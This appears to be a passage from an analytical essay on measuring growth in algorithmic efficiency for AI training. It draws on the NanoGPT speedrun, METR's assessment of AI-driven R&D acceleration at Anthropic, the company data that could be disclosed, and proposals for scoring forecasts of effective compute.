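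A worldwide pause in scaling would be the strongest natural experiment, but it would leave no company still scaling to compare with the others.

### A target that doesn't move

A is easiest to measure when the target never changes. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss has fallen 700-fold since 2019. Much of the effort behind such measurements comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible.

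This kind of measurement is clean because it doesn't require assuming a curve F or combining different benchmarks. A recipe either reaches the target loss or doesn't, and anyone can repeat the run for a small sum. A multiplier from the contest can't be a residual of a leading model's score, because the contest doesn't involve a leading model.

The unit still needs care, because newer chips and better software reduce training time without reducing FLOP. One speedrun entry gained 9% in speed by upgrading the software library that runs the training. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours, while nanochat took three hours on eight newer chips. That is a 56-fold fall in hours, a 224-fold fall in chip-hours and about a 600-fold fall in dollars, but none of these ratios is A.

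The contest also has a narrow target, a small model's ability to predict text, so it rewards methods that work at that size and misses improvements that matter only in large runs. It doesn't measure post-training or any ability that GPT-2 lacked. Contestants also have years to tune their recipes to one loss on one collection of text. The 700-fold figure is therefore good evidence that people can find large savings, but weak evidence about how fast A grows for leading models.

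Researchers could test how narrow it is by including the 2019 recipe and the latest winning recipe in the retraining design. A large multiplier would make this test expensive. If the saving in FLOP were also 700-fold, testing it against a new-recipe run of 10^21 FLOP would mean training the old recipe with 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $1.5 million. On some tasks, the old recipe would probably catch up with much less compute than that.

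In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to estimate what it costs to raise A. Based on interviews with contributors, it estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes about $2,500 of human labor. At that rate, doubling the speed would cost about $175,000. METR then gave an AI agent the same problem and counted the cost of running the agent and its experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars, much sooner than people's did. METR calls the spending level at which the agent and people are equally productive the "expenditure horizon".

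This measures part of an ideas production function, where the input is dollars and the output is training speed. A forecast in which AI researchers steadily raise A would look worse if agents kept stalling in the same way as companies gave them more money. But the agent's curve comes from a single run, and agents may do better on newer problems because a mature contest has few easy improvements left.

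### Records inside the companies

Companies already have most of the data that these tests need. Cunningham and colleagues list what they could publish:

| Data | What outsiders have now | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training | Uncertain estimates | Measuring T without inferring it from scores |
| Compute savings at several scales | Academic experiments on small models | Checking whether A is constant |
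| Researchers and engineers, counted separately | Total staff, growing about 2–3× a year | Measuring H |
| Compute spent on experiments, by subject and year | An estimate that they took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | Measuring K |
| Compute spent on running AI researchers | Almost nothing | Measuring AI's share of the effort |

Publishing these figures would cost little, but it would help competitors. Most of the tests need only growth rates, which would reveal less than totals.

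METR has come closer to such records than anyone else outside a company, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

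Its main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which METR says may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

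As Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

This evidence doesn't measure A directly, but it implies a growth rate for A that somebody could check. Suppose Anthropic's T has grown 4× a year throughout and its A used to grow 3×, so E grew 12×. If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of E, a 1.9-fold speedup in capability growth means E now grows about 112× a year. T still accounts for 4× of that, so A must be growing about 28×. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the speedup implies that A is growing between about 4× and 340× a year.

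The 28-fold gain in compute efficiency is a residual, so it shouldn't be treated as a discovery about algorithms. But Anthropic could test it by training small models with its October 2025 and October 2026 recipes and checking whether the newer recipe needs about a 28th of the compute to reach the same performance. If it needed a fifth, then the index, the assumed curve or the idea of a single multiplier would be wrong.

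Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards in the same way. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and didn't see the unredacted report. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace without extra compute growth requires A to grow two to three times as fast. If researchers' labor and experimental compute matter equally, labor must be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff report about a twelvefold speed-up.

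The agreement is interesting because the staff's reports don't come from the capability index, but it is fragile. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, where compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, the same two- to threefold rise requires labor to be 8 to 27 times as productive, even before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

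METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the material it saw, which included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute spent on each, and Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results. If Anthropic predicts its models' scores from compute and measured improvements before training them, it already has the out-of-sample test that outsiders lack.

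Outsiders also can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI, which Anthropic redacted, or its reasons for seeing no bottleneck ahead. Nor can they rule out nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. nostalgebraist sees Anthropic's change of pace in the ordinary ECI, while Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could reflect a single jump with no lasting change, but that the internal models rule this out.

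Full disclosure might not end the argument, because an evaluator and a company can disagree even when they have the same private documents. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

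### Forecasts on the record

The easiest test to run takes only a few people's time. Forecasters publish separate predictions for models that don't exist yet, based on effective compute, training compute alone, and the date, and somebody scores them once the models are released. This tests whether A, the algorithmic efficiency term in effective compute, improves a forecast.

In advance, the forecasters must either fix A's growth rate or state exactly which retraining result will set it. They must also specify the version of the index, the source of T, and which models count, such as each large company's best public model on a given day.

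The three forecasts differ only if compute growth changes. If T's growth falls from 4× to 2× a year, the forecast based on the date is still a gain of about 16 ECI points a year, compared with about 12 for effective compute and about 8 for training compute alone. If individual models scatter around the right forecast with a standard deviation of four points, about five models from different companies would be enough to tell the three forecasts apart. Five models from one company would share a recipe, so an unusually good or bad recipe would shift all their scores.

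Companies keep T secret, so a forecaster can publish a formula instead of a number and let an auditor fill in T. An organization with METR's access could calculate the formula's errors for many models and publish only the totals, which would reveal little about any one training run.

Measuring capability may be the harder part. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in their paper's title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". If the scatter doubled to eight points, the test would need about twenty models instead of five, which is more independent leading models than the industry releases in a year.

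In August 2025, a METR pilot study registered a forecast about effective compute. Experts gave a median 20% chance that its growth would speed up threefold by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. If it happens, their Brier scores will be 0.64 and 0.85, and if it doesn't, 0.04 and less than 0.01. Scoring these forecasts requires measuring A's growth, and the methods in use disagree widely. A question about effective compute can be scored only if whoever asks it specifies the recipes to retrain, the sizes to train them at and the tests to match them on.
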